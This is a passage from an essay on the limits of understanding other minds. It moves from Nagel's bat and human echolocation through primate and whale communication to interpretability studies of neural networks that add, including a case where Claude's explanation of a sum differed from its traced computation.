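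Akins imagined a "wingflapper" inside the bat's brain, who reads the insect's distance and direction off a panel of dials and moves the wings accordingly. A few simple rules could do the same job, such as turning sharply upwards whenever something large looms ahead. Akins therefore thought that the bat probably does not perceive a world of objects through its sonar, and that it may have no point of view at all, in which case Nagel was wondering about something that does not exist.

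Allen-Hermanson replies that bats are much more flexible than this. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the catch or goes back to the approach instead of starting its search again, as if it remembered what it was chasing. Bats can also see, and some seem to steer by fences and clumps of trees. Even if they hunted by sonar unconsciously, there could still be something it is like for a bat to look at a tree. These are good objections to Akins's tentative claim that bats have no viewpoint, but not to her method, since Allen-Hermanson also argues from what bats can detect, remember and do.

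In another paper, *A bat without qualities?*, Akins (1993) answered Nagel more directly. She objected to the common feeling that science could describe what a bat's experience represents but not how it feels, because it assumes that we can separate the two. She asked readers to try to imagine an experience that feels exactly like their present visual experience but represents quite different objects. In her summary for Simon Fraser University's *Recent Articles & Abstracts*, she granted that the separation seems imaginable for something as simple as hearing middle C, but denied that we can make sense of it for a complex scene. In her view, we therefore cannot tell in advance what a complete science of bats would leave out.

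Nordby knew the science of colour but did not know what red looks like. He could not see differences of hue, so he lacked both what colour vision represents and how it feels. His case shows that someone can learn a great deal of the science without getting either, but it is not a counterexample, because it does not show that someone can have one without the other.

### An objective phenomenology

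At the end of his essay, Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the character of an experience, at least in part, to creatures that cannot have it, without depending on empathy or imagination. He suggested starting with people, by trying to explain to someone blind from birth what seeing is like. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" would be of little use, but that the structure of perception might be easier to convey. For example, a blind person can learn that orange looks more like red than like blue, and that nothing looks both reddish and greenish all over. Researchers could likewise work out which echoes a bat can tell apart and which it treats as similar.

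Donald Griffin, one of the discoverers of echolocation in bats, complained that Nagel's attitude was "paralytic perfectionism", which gave scientists an excuse not to investigate. Nagel has since denied that he ever ruled such research out. In *Objective bat phenomenology*, he protests that the scientist Carolyn Ristau is wrong to read him as saying that a bat's experience is completely unknowable to us, and says the discoveries she describes are precisely the kind he had in mind. His disagreement with Akins is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both expect science to reveal a good deal about the bat's experience, but they disagree about whether there is reason to think it will miss part of that experience.

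We can know what a bat can tell apart without knowing what it experiences. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they do not see, a condition called blindsight. A bat could in principle respond to some echoes without experiencing them. We need some further reason, such as its likeness to other mammals, to think it experiences the differences it detects.

### People who click

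Some blind people click with their tongues and use the echoes to sense their surroundings. Nagel mentioned them in a footnote, allowing that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind people who had echolocated with clicks daily for more than three years. They could detect a change of 3 centimetres in the distance of a disk half a metre away, and of 7 centimetres at a metre and a half. When the echo was weaker, they clicked more loudly and more often. A change of 3 centimetres alters the echo's delay by about 175 microseconds, so the big brown bats were far more sensitive, though their task was different.

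Adults can learn to echolocate fairly quickly. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained blind and sighted people aged 21 to 79 in 20 two-hour sessions over ten weeks. In each session, the learners judged which of two disks was larger and which way a plank was tilted. They also found their way through a virtual maze made from recorded echoes, and explored real places by clicking, with an experimenter guiding them. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and in some cases did about as well as experts. The sighted learners sometimes did better than the blind ones, perhaps because they were younger.

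People trained for 10 weeks in click-based echolocation seem to have learned more than careful listening. Thaler and Norman (2021), in *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization*, found that the training made no difference to how well blind people located ordinary sounds. *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* (2024) reports those brain changes after the same programme.

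It is less clear that the training gave anyone a new kind of experience. The tasks measured what people could tell apart, not what the echoes were like for them. Something probably changed for a woman who now notices a doorway by clicking at it, but she had been hearing echoes all her life, and the change may have been a refinement of ordinary hearing. Asking her would help, though people can be wrong about their own perception. Some blind people used to think that they felt nearby obstacles on the skin of their faces. In the 1940s, psychologists at Cornell University found that people who could detect obstacles walked into them when their ears were blocked.

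A person who is expert at echolocating by clicking probably has a somewhat better idea of what it is like to be a bat than other people. Nagel could accept this, because he thought that someone who can partly take up a point of view can partly conceive of it. Nobody knows how much closer ten weeks of clicking brings a person to a bat's experience, since we have only human experience to compare.

### Experience and shared practices

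Nagel wrote that anyone who has been shut in with an excited bat has met "a fundamentally alien form of life". He meant a kind of animal, whereas Wittgenstein used "form of life" to mean a background of shared activities. Nagel argued that we cannot conceive of some experiences because our senses and brains differ from the bat's, not because we lack shared practices. According to the shared-practice argument, we cannot grasp what an agent's words and actions mean because we do not take part in its life.

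Either barrier could exist without the other. Nordby grew up among people who used colour words and learned to use them himself, but he did not learn from this what red looks like. The people who learned to echolocate were taught by other people. If they gained some idea of what sonar is like, they got it by using their own ears, not by joining in the life of bats.

Nagel's argument doesn't support the shared-practice argument either, because agents can mean the same thing by their words while having very different experiences. When a blind man who navigates by clicking and a sighted woman agree that a door is open, they mean the same thing, although he heard that it was open and she saw it. The two arguments may overlap somewhat on reasons, though. Someone who had never felt pain could know that a neighbour with a migraine draws the curtains to stop it, but might not appreciate how strong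 a reason that is. We could misjudge how much something matters to a bat in the same way.

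## Monkey alarm calls and sperm whale codas

Researchers can't ask a vervet monkey what it meant by an alarm call, but they can play the call to other vervets and watch what they do. This shows how listeners respond, which is not the same as what the call means to the monkey that gives it. Like humans, vervets fear leopards, quarrel with their neighbours and look after their young, so people can make fairly good guesses about them. Sperm whales spend much of their lives hunting in deep, dark water. Researchers can find a great deal of structure in an animal's calls without knowing how listeners respond, and they have so far learned more about how sperm whale calls are built than about what the calls are for.

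### Three calls and three ways to escape

In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) reported on three groups of vervets they had followed for 14 months in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. The monkeys gave short tonal calls when they saw leopards, low grunts when they saw martial eagles and high-pitched "chutters" when they saw pythons. Monkeys on the ground responded to each call in ways that suit how that predator hunts. They tended to run up trees when they heard the leopard call, look up or run into bushes when they heard the eagle call, and look down when they heard the snake call.

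The listeners might have seen the predators themselves, so the team played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was present. They filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and ten seconds after each call. The table shows the number of trials in which at least one monkey on the ground spent longer on a given behavior after the call than before it.

| Recorded call | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
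|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The leopard call sent monkeys up a tree in fewer than half the trials, but the three calls clearly had different effects. The differences remained when the team varied the length of the calls and made them equally loud. This counts against the idea that a call shows only how frightened the caller is.

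The experiment does not show whether the eagle call means something like "eagle" or "take cover", a small version of Quine's problem about rabbits. Monkeys on the ground sometimes ran into bushes when they heard the call, while monkeys in a tree sometimes ran out of the tree. These different responses fit "eagle" slightly better than they fit any single command.

Young vervets seem to learn which animals to give alarm calls at. Infants gave eagle calls at pigeons and falling leaves, and snake calls at long thin objects. Adults gave eagle calls mainly at martial eagles and ignored most of the hundred or more species they regularly saw.

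### Whether vervets group calls by sound or by meaning

People usually judge "treachery" to be closer to "deceit" than to "lechery", although it sounds more like "lechery". In experiments published in 1988, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth tested whether vervets also compare calls by what they stand for. They describe the results in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996).

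The experiments relied on habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that keeps proving false. Female vervets often give a long trill, or "wrr", when they see a neighbouring group approaching. If the meeting turns into chases and fights, they often give a chutter instead. Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one female's wrr to another monkey when no other group was near, until the listener stopped reacting. They then played the same female's chutter, and the listener hardly reacted. In another test, a listener who had stopped reacting to one monkey's leopard call still reacted strongly to that monkey's eagle call.

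The test with leopard and eagle calls would prove little by itself, because those calls differ in sound as well as in what they stand for. The wrr and the chutter are better evidence, since they sound different but both concern another group. *Conceptual semantics in a non-human primate* (1999) reports a similar result for Diana monkeys in West Africa. The monkeys heard two calls five minutes apart, and their response depended on whether both calls concerned the same thing, not on whether they sounded alike.

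A wrr and a chutter may still merely put the listener in the same mood. A vervet that had learned not to worry when a particular female called about a neighbouring group might ignore both calls without having anything like a concept of "another group".

### Dennett's ladder and Morgan's canon

Daniel Dennett used the vervets in a 1983 paper to show how his intentional stance works. This is his method of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Suppose a vervet called Tom sees a leopard and gives the leopard call, and another called Sam hears it. Dennett set out several interpretations, each of which credits Tom with a more complicated mind than the one before:

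- Tom has no beliefs or desires about Sam. Leopards make him anxious, and the call is a symptom of his anxiety.
- Tom wants Sam to run into the trees.
- Tom wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard.
- Tom wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees.
- Tom wants Sam to recognise that Tom wants him to believe that there is a leopard.

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. The rule favours the start of this list. Dennett preferred to try the more generous interpretations and see which predictions came true. If the call were only a symptom of anxiety, for example, a vervet should give it even when alone. But Dennett reported Seyfarth's observation that males travelling alone between groups climb a tree silently when they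 meet a leopard.

A follower of Morgan can reply that a leopard causes a vervet to call only when other vervets are near. That may well be right, but if each new observation requires another such condition, the reflex explanation may become more complicated than the explanation that Tom wants Sam to run. Under Morgan's canon, we should still prefer the reflex explanation because it attributes a simpler mind to Tom, even if the theory itself is more complicated.

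To support the interpretations in which Tom wants Sam to believe something, we would need evidence that callers take account of what their listeners know. Cheney and Seyfarth looked for this by showing captive macaque mothers food or a frightening person with a net, sometimes when their offspring could see too. The mothers did no more to alert offspring who had not seen the food or person than offspring who had. Cheney and Seyfarth concluded that monkeys do not call in order to change one another's minds. The evidence on chimpanzees is less clear. In a 2012 study in Uganda, wild chimpanzees that found a model snake called more often when their companions had not yet seen it.

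An experiment on baboons in Botswana illustrates how hard it is to infer what a caller intends from how a listener responds. A dominant female baboon who has just threatened another female sometimes grunts to her afterwards. As Cheney and Seyfarth describe, researchers later played the dominant female's scream to her victim, who might take it as a sign of more trouble. In 15 pairs, victims looked towards the loudspeaker for less time if the dominant female had grunted to them after the fight. The grunt therefore worked as a reconciliation. The dominant female may have meant to reassure her victim, but the victim would respond the same way if the dominant female was simply in a friendly mood and the victim had learned that females who grunt rarely attack.

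### What monkeys inherit and what they learn

The original vervet study compared calls that the monkeys gave to different predators, but vervets also make similar sounds when they fight. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, measured the old recordings with software. A statistical procedure matched 98.7% of 235 calls by females to the right predator. When the team added calls from fights within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4%. The leopard calls remained distinct, but about a fifth of the calls from fights within a group were misclassified as eagle alarms. Vervets may need context to tell what some of these calls are about.

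Green monkeys, a West African species whose last common ancestor with vervets lived about two million years ago, provide evidence about whether the calls are inborn or learned. Researchers who had never heard them give alarm calls at birds of prey flew a drone over them. *Conserved alarm calls but rapid auditory learning in monkey responses* (Wegdell, Hammerschmidt and Fischer, 2019) reports that the monkeys' calls at the drone closely resembled vervets' eagle alarms. According to *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020), the statistical procedure correctly separated 95.2% of the females' drone calls from their calls at model leopards and snakes. When the researchers played the sound of the drone over the next few days, the monkeys scanned the sky. They had quickly learned what the unfamiliar sound meant, but their call at the drone seems to be largely inborn.

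Fischer concludes that the calls have what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as when dark clouds mean rain. This is a problem for premise 2 of the shared-practice argument, which holds that practices fix meanings. As far as anyone knows, no monkey teaches another which call to give for an eagle or corrects it for giving the wrong one. A defender can answer that the argument concerns only the kind of meaning that words have. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that we can't understand vervet calls.

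### Pairs of bonobo calls

Human language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) looked for compositionality in the calls of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They concluded that every type of bonobo call occurs in at least one compositional pair, and that in three pairs one call modifies the other. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* illustrates this kind of modification by comparing "blond dancer", which describes someone who is both blond and a dancer, with "bad dancer", where "bad" modifies "dancer" and doesn't mean that the dancer is a bad person.

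The researchers noted what was happening whenever a bonobo called, rather than playing calls to the bonobos. They used a statistical method to place each call on a map, so that calls from similar circumstances lay close together, then compared the position of each pair of calls with the positions of the two calls in it. For example, they interpreted a peep as "I would like to…" and a whistle as "Let's stay together", and found that bonobos used the two together in tense social situations.

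In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) tested the method. The data contained 735 observations of 30 bonobos, with 336 features of the circumstances, but only 5 to 18 observations of each pair. The team replaced the features with random ones, so that there was nothing to find, and ran the main steps of the analysis on 10,000 such datasets. The usual standard allows false positives in about 5% of datasets, but this method produced them in 34.5%. When the team kept the gaps in the original data, where observers had not recorded a feature, the figure rose to 84.3%. They then shuffled the names of the calls in the real data and redrew the map each time. About 26% of the shuffled versions separated the types of call at least as well as the real data did.

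This removes most of the support for the claim about bonobos, though it does not show that the claim is false. The shuffling test covered all 26 types of single call and pair at once, and it could have missed a real difference in a few of them. Playback would be a more direct test. The New York Times (2025) described an experiment in which chimpanzees only glanced over for a few seconds when they heard an "alarm-huu" or a "waa-bark" alone. When they heard the two together, some leapt into a tree, as apes often do when a snake is nearby. But *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025) points out that two calls may work together without forming a phrase. A listener who hears "danger" and then "come here" from the same animal can treat them as separate messages and still work out what to do.

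### Davidson and Beck on animal thought

Davidson would have objected to every interpretation on Dennett's list except the one that gives Tom no beliefs or desires. He accepted that we can predict what animals do by attributing beliefs to them, but said we can do the same with a heat-seeking missile. He took an example from Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. We naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be the oldest. Nothing the dog does seems to settle this.

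His main argument, in "Rational Animals" (1982), goes roughly like this:

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief, because it must be able to find out that it was wrong.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is true.
3. Only a creature with language can grasp this difference.
4. Therefore a creature without language has no beliefs.

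Davidson admitted he did not know how to prove the third step. The first step is also doubtful. A vervet that hears an eagle call, looks up, sees an empty sky and goes back to feeding seems to have corrected a mistake, and it need not have thought about its own beliefs to do this. Davidson could say that the vervet merely changed its behaviour, but he would need to explain why a belief requires more than this.

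In "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" (2013), Jacob Beck agrees with Davidson that our sentences fit animals badly, but he holds that animals do think. Their thoughts, he argues, probably have a different format from our sentences. A photograph of a leopard in a tree, for example, has a definite content, but no sentence captures exactly what it shows. Beck has also written about the approximate sense of quantity that many animals have. A monkey might see that the group across the river is larger than its own. "There are 23 of them" would be too exact a report of its thought, and "there are a lot of them" would leave something out.

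Davidson's view implies that an animal without language has no thoughts for us to translate. On Beck's view, we can translate its thoughts only roughly, but we may still predict what it will do and learn how it represents the things around it. Beck's view fits the monkey research better, because researchers have learned a good deal about what vervets distinguish without finding sentences that match their thoughts.

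Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, also accepts that animals have concepts, including some that we may lack. But he links sharing a concept to sharing a form of life. A dog that presses a button to ask for a walk lives in its owner's house and goes on the walks, whereas nobody lives with a sperm whale in this way.

### How sperm whales build their codas

Sperm whales communicate in codas, short patterns of clicks that usually last less than two seconds. They exchange codas when they socialise and between long dives for food. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,719 codas from a clan of about 400 whales in the eastern Caribbean. Earlier researchers had sorted this clan's codas into 21 types. Sharma and colleagues argued that whales build codas from four features.

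Rhythm is the pattern of gaps between clicks, regardless of how long the coda lasts. A coda with gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds has the same rhythm as one with gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, because in both the gaps take up a quarter, a quarter and a half of the total time. The two codas differ in tempo, which is the category their total length falls into. The whales used 18 rhythms and 5 tempos. They also varied the length of their codas slightly from one to the next, which the team called rubato. About 4% of codas had an extra click at the end, called an ornament.

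If a coda can have any of 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, with or without an ornament, and can lengthen, shorten or stay the same, there are 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 combinations. A choice among 540 equally likely combinations carries log₂ 540, or about 9.1, bits of information, compared with about 4.4 bits for 21 types. Both figures are upper limits. The whales used only about 143 of the combinations often, and a measurable difference carries a message only if it matters to whales. Sharma and colleagues did not claim to know what any coda means, and they did not play codas to whales.

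*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (2025) proposes that codas also differ in a way that resembles the difference between vowels. People can sing "ah" and "ee" on the same note because the vocal folds set the pitch, while the shape of the mouth and throat determines the vowel. Sperm whale clicks likewise differ in which frequencies are strongest. The paper distinguishes an "a" pattern from an "i" pattern, and the same click rhythm can occur with either. This similarity in how the sounds are built does not show that whales treat the two patterns as different signals. If they do, a transcript that records only the timing of the clicks leaves out part of what they are saying.

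### Whether the whales are having a conversation

Sharma and colleagues also found that when two whales' codas overlapped, their lengths differed by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap. The team took this as a sign that whales hear and match each other's rubato.

Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, retested these claims on the same data. To find out how often whales would seem to take turns by chance, Cordivari shuffled the gaps between each whale's own codas. This kept each whale's calling rate but removed any coordination between whales. One whale began within two seconds of another's finishing in 13.6% of neighbouring pairs of codas in the real recordings, compared with 23.4% in the shuffled ones. The real whales overlapped much more often than in comparisons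 of this kind, and otherwise tended to leave longer pauses. If these figures are right, their exchanges are more like singing together than like a human conversation. The figures depend on the whales having been within about 750 metres of one another, because sound from a distant whale reaches the recorder late.

The retest supported rubato as a real pattern within each whale's codas. Different whales' codas also lengthened and shortened together to some extent, but Cordivari found the same amount of matching in altered recordings where the whales could not have been responding to each other. The evidence on ornaments was weaker, because their link to the beginnings and ends of sequences appeared only when the analysis divided the recordings in particular ways.

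Yogev Israeli (2026), in *לא רק אותות בודדים* ("Not only single signals"), describes another analysis, based on thousands of click sequences from the Caribbean. It found that a whale's codas depend on up to ten earlier codas from another whale. This would be evidence that whales keep track of an exchange, as long as the same dependence does not appear in recordings without real coordination.

Several of the researchers behind these studies work with Project CETI, a nonprofit that conducts research in Dominica and uses machine learning and robotics to try to translate sperm whale communication. Its latest result concerns shipping noise (National Geographic, *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls*, 2026). *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several whales shortened the gaps between their clicks and favoured one click pattern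 when vessels were around. This usefully connects codas with something people can observe independently. But the whales may be adjusting their calls to the noise without communicating about it, as people do when they raise their voices in a noisy restaurant.

### Translation without a dictionary

Computers can learn to translate between some human languages without seeing any examples of translation between them. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when this could work for whales. They imagined a mermaid fluent in English and sperm whale, and defined a translator's error as the proportion of whale texts it would translate differently from her. If whales discussed something English has no words for, she might have to write "something about echolocation".

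The computer has no access to the mermaid, only a collection of whale texts and a "prior", which scores how plausible each English sentence would be as a translation of something a whale might say. It chooses the translator whose results are most plausible overall. This method resembles the principle of charity, because it assumes that whales mostly say things that make sense to us.

The paper illustrates the idea with Welsh. Suppose we know that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and sharks eat other sharks. We then come across three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in all three, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it must be the shark, the only one of these animals that eats its own kind. "Eog" is then the salmon and "bennog" the herring.

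For languages of this sort, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the error is very likely to be at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things English has words for, r is the number the whale language has words for, and m is the number of whale texts. The average number of relations each thing has to others, such as eating or being eaten, is d, which is a rough measure of how complex the language is. The letter α measures common ground. It is 1 if all these relations are the same in the whale language and English, and close to 0 if hardly any are.

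More recordings increase m and shrink the second term towards zero, but they don't affect the first term, which shrinks only if the language is more complex or there is more common ground. If α fell from 0.4 to 0.2, d would have to be four times as large to keep the first term the same. A complex language is easier to translate because each word has more connections to others, so a wrong guess about one word leads to more nonsense elsewhere.

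Their second model does not assume that sentences are made of words. It assumes only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", would be nonsense in either language. The error is then roughly proportional to

log |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of translators the computer has to choose from, |T| is the number of different texts in the whale language, and α is now the proportion of possible texts that both languages rule out as nonsense. Again, more recordings help only up to a point, and a larger language is easier to translate.

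The team tested both results on artificial languages, not on animals. The theory also assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates, that the prior gives every correct translation a nonzero probability, and that someone has already turned the whales' sounds into text. Nobody knows whether codas meet these conditions, or whether they are complex enough for the method to work.

The theory also assumes the mermaid, who shares the whales' life as well as ours. Quine would deny that her translation is the only correct one. Someone who accepts premise 3, that only those who share a practice can grasp its meanings, could agree that she understands whales and still deny that we could. The theory offers a partial answer. With enough common ground, a computer could use the plausibility of translations to learn to translate nearly as she does, without anyone living among whales. But the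 theory gives us no way to measure the common ground beforehand, and if there is very little, more recordings will not help.

### Talking back to animals

Yossi Yovel, one of the researchers who studied fruit bat quarrels, and the biologist Oded Rechavi proposed a stricter test of communication with animals in "AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge" (2023). To pass, people must use the animal's own signals instead of teaching it new ones, and they must do so in several kinds of situation, not just courtship or danger. The animal must also respond measurably, as it would to a member of its own species.

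A dog with talking buttons fails this test because it has learned signals that people made for it. The vervet experiments used the monkeys' own calls, and the monkeys responded appropriately, but the calls concerned only predators and neighbouring groups, and nobody answered the monkeys. In 2021, researchers in Alaska played a recorded contact call to a humpback whale named Twain, who called back repeatedly for about 20 minutes and roughly matched the timing of the playback. This was an exchange of sorts, but the researchers used only one call and did not know exactly what it meant.

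Passing the test would show that people could use a whale's signals successfully, but perhaps not that they knew what the signals meant to the whale. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. Researchers could make this less likely by looking for situations in which rival translations predict different behaviour, as Everett did when he showed Pirahã speakers a shrinking row of objects. If a coda might mean either "come here" or "I am here", for instance, they could play it to a whale with a good reason to stay where it was, such as a young calf beside it, and see whether the whale answered without approaching. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that playback could have lasting effects on an already very vulnerable population.

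## Neural networks that add

Researchers can play a call to a whale, but they can't follow what happens in its brain as it replies. In a neural network, they can record every step between input and output and change any step to see what difference it makes. Addition is a good task to study this way because everyone agrees on the right answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one small network adds.

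### Adding with waves

The network adds modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks add modulo 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The inputs run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input showed that 60 comes after 59.

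The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

To see what the network had learned, imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. For a given frequency k, the number a sits k × a marks clockwise from the top. If k is 14, the number 1 sits at mark 14, 2 at mark 28, and 9 at mark 13, because 9 × 14 = 126 is one full turn and 13 marks more. The network represents this position by two values, cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), and does the same for the second number, b. It then combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

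cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The result is the position of a + b on the dial. A sum of 113 or more simply goes past the top and starts again, which takes care of the remainder. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. It gave them somewhat different weights, but the table treats them as equal and shows the scores of three possible answers to 60 + 70.

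| Frequency k | Answer 17 | Answer 18 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

For 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every wave has completed a whole number of cycles and is at its peak. No other answer puts any wave exactly at its peak, but some come close. Frequency 14 alone barely distinguishes 17 from 25, which scores 0.998, because the two numbers sit on neighbouring marks of its dial. Frequencies 35 and 52 rule out 25.

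### Removing parts of the network

To test whether the network uses the waves found in it, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation and measured the effect on the network's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting its performance. The team also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons (its simple computing units), each with a formula built from waves of a single frequency. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by 3%.

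They then used the explanation to study how the network had learned. The wave mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, long before the network did well on new ones. The sudden improvement came later, while training was removing the memorised answers. It removed them because it included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and they needed more weight than the waves did. Someone looking only at the network's answers after 8,000 passes would have concluded that it was still just memorising.

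This is a strong example of explaining a mechanism, and the researchers didn't need to share a practice with the network to do it. But they did have a good deal in common with it. They had set the task, knew the right answers, and already understood the mathematics of the waves.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime show how much the last point matters. They had seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. The corresponding tool for multiplication reveals a simple method. The network treats each number as a power of some fixed number and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, and so does 2 × 6 = 12. Mathematicians had long known this trick, but the network was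 hard to understand until someone looked for it.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks do this kind of addition by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention, the step that sets how much each part of the input counts, tended to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team called the Clock. When the team fixed the attention in advance, the networks tended to use a different method, which the team called the Pizza.

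A Pizza network also places both numbers on a dial, but then finds the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both make 6, and the halfway point of each pair lies on the line from the centre to 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also make 6 modulo 12, and their halfway point lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the pizza that contains the halfway point.

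This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, but the sums differ. In the Pizza method, each wave's score therefore has an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which shrinks towards zero as the numbers approach opposite sides of the dial. Using several dials compensates for this, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single dial, and 91.4% with three.

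The extra factor also distinguished the methods. With one dial isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Some networks used several methods at once, and a few used neither of these two. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every sum but compute it differently.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both.

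A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks do something similar but approximate. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on its dial. In the sum 60 + 70, frequency 14 leaves 9, 17 and 25 as good candidates, and frequency 35 eliminates 9 and 25. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers and for both prime and non-prime moduli. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the correct answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted this well.

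Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail a description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare the case to a standard search procedure, which programmers can implement with different ways of storing data. Their description works better for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use. But predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its dials requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

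### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the AI company's models at the time, added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the answer as about 92, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

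The component for adding a final 6 and a final 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as it should if the component does what they thought.

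Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the trace showed the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums themselves without such help.

Claude's reply misdescribed how it reached the answer but justified it well. A person who sees at once that 36 + 59 is 95 might likewise recite the school method when asked how she knew. Explaining the mechanism is different from grasping the reasons here, because the reason Claude gave supports 95 but does not seem to have produced it. Anthropic warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that some of what the trace shows may come from the method itself.

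### Kripke's question about machines

Kripke's sceptic asked what makes it true that someone means addition and not quus, a function that agrees with addition on every sum they have done so far but differs on others. For the small network, anyone can run all 12,769 possible pairs and compare the answers with addition modulo 113, which leaves no untested pair on which a rival function could differ. One could still claim that each symbol stands for twice its usual number, since the table of answers would remain correct. But that is like shifting what every name refers to, which Davidson thought was possible for human languages too.

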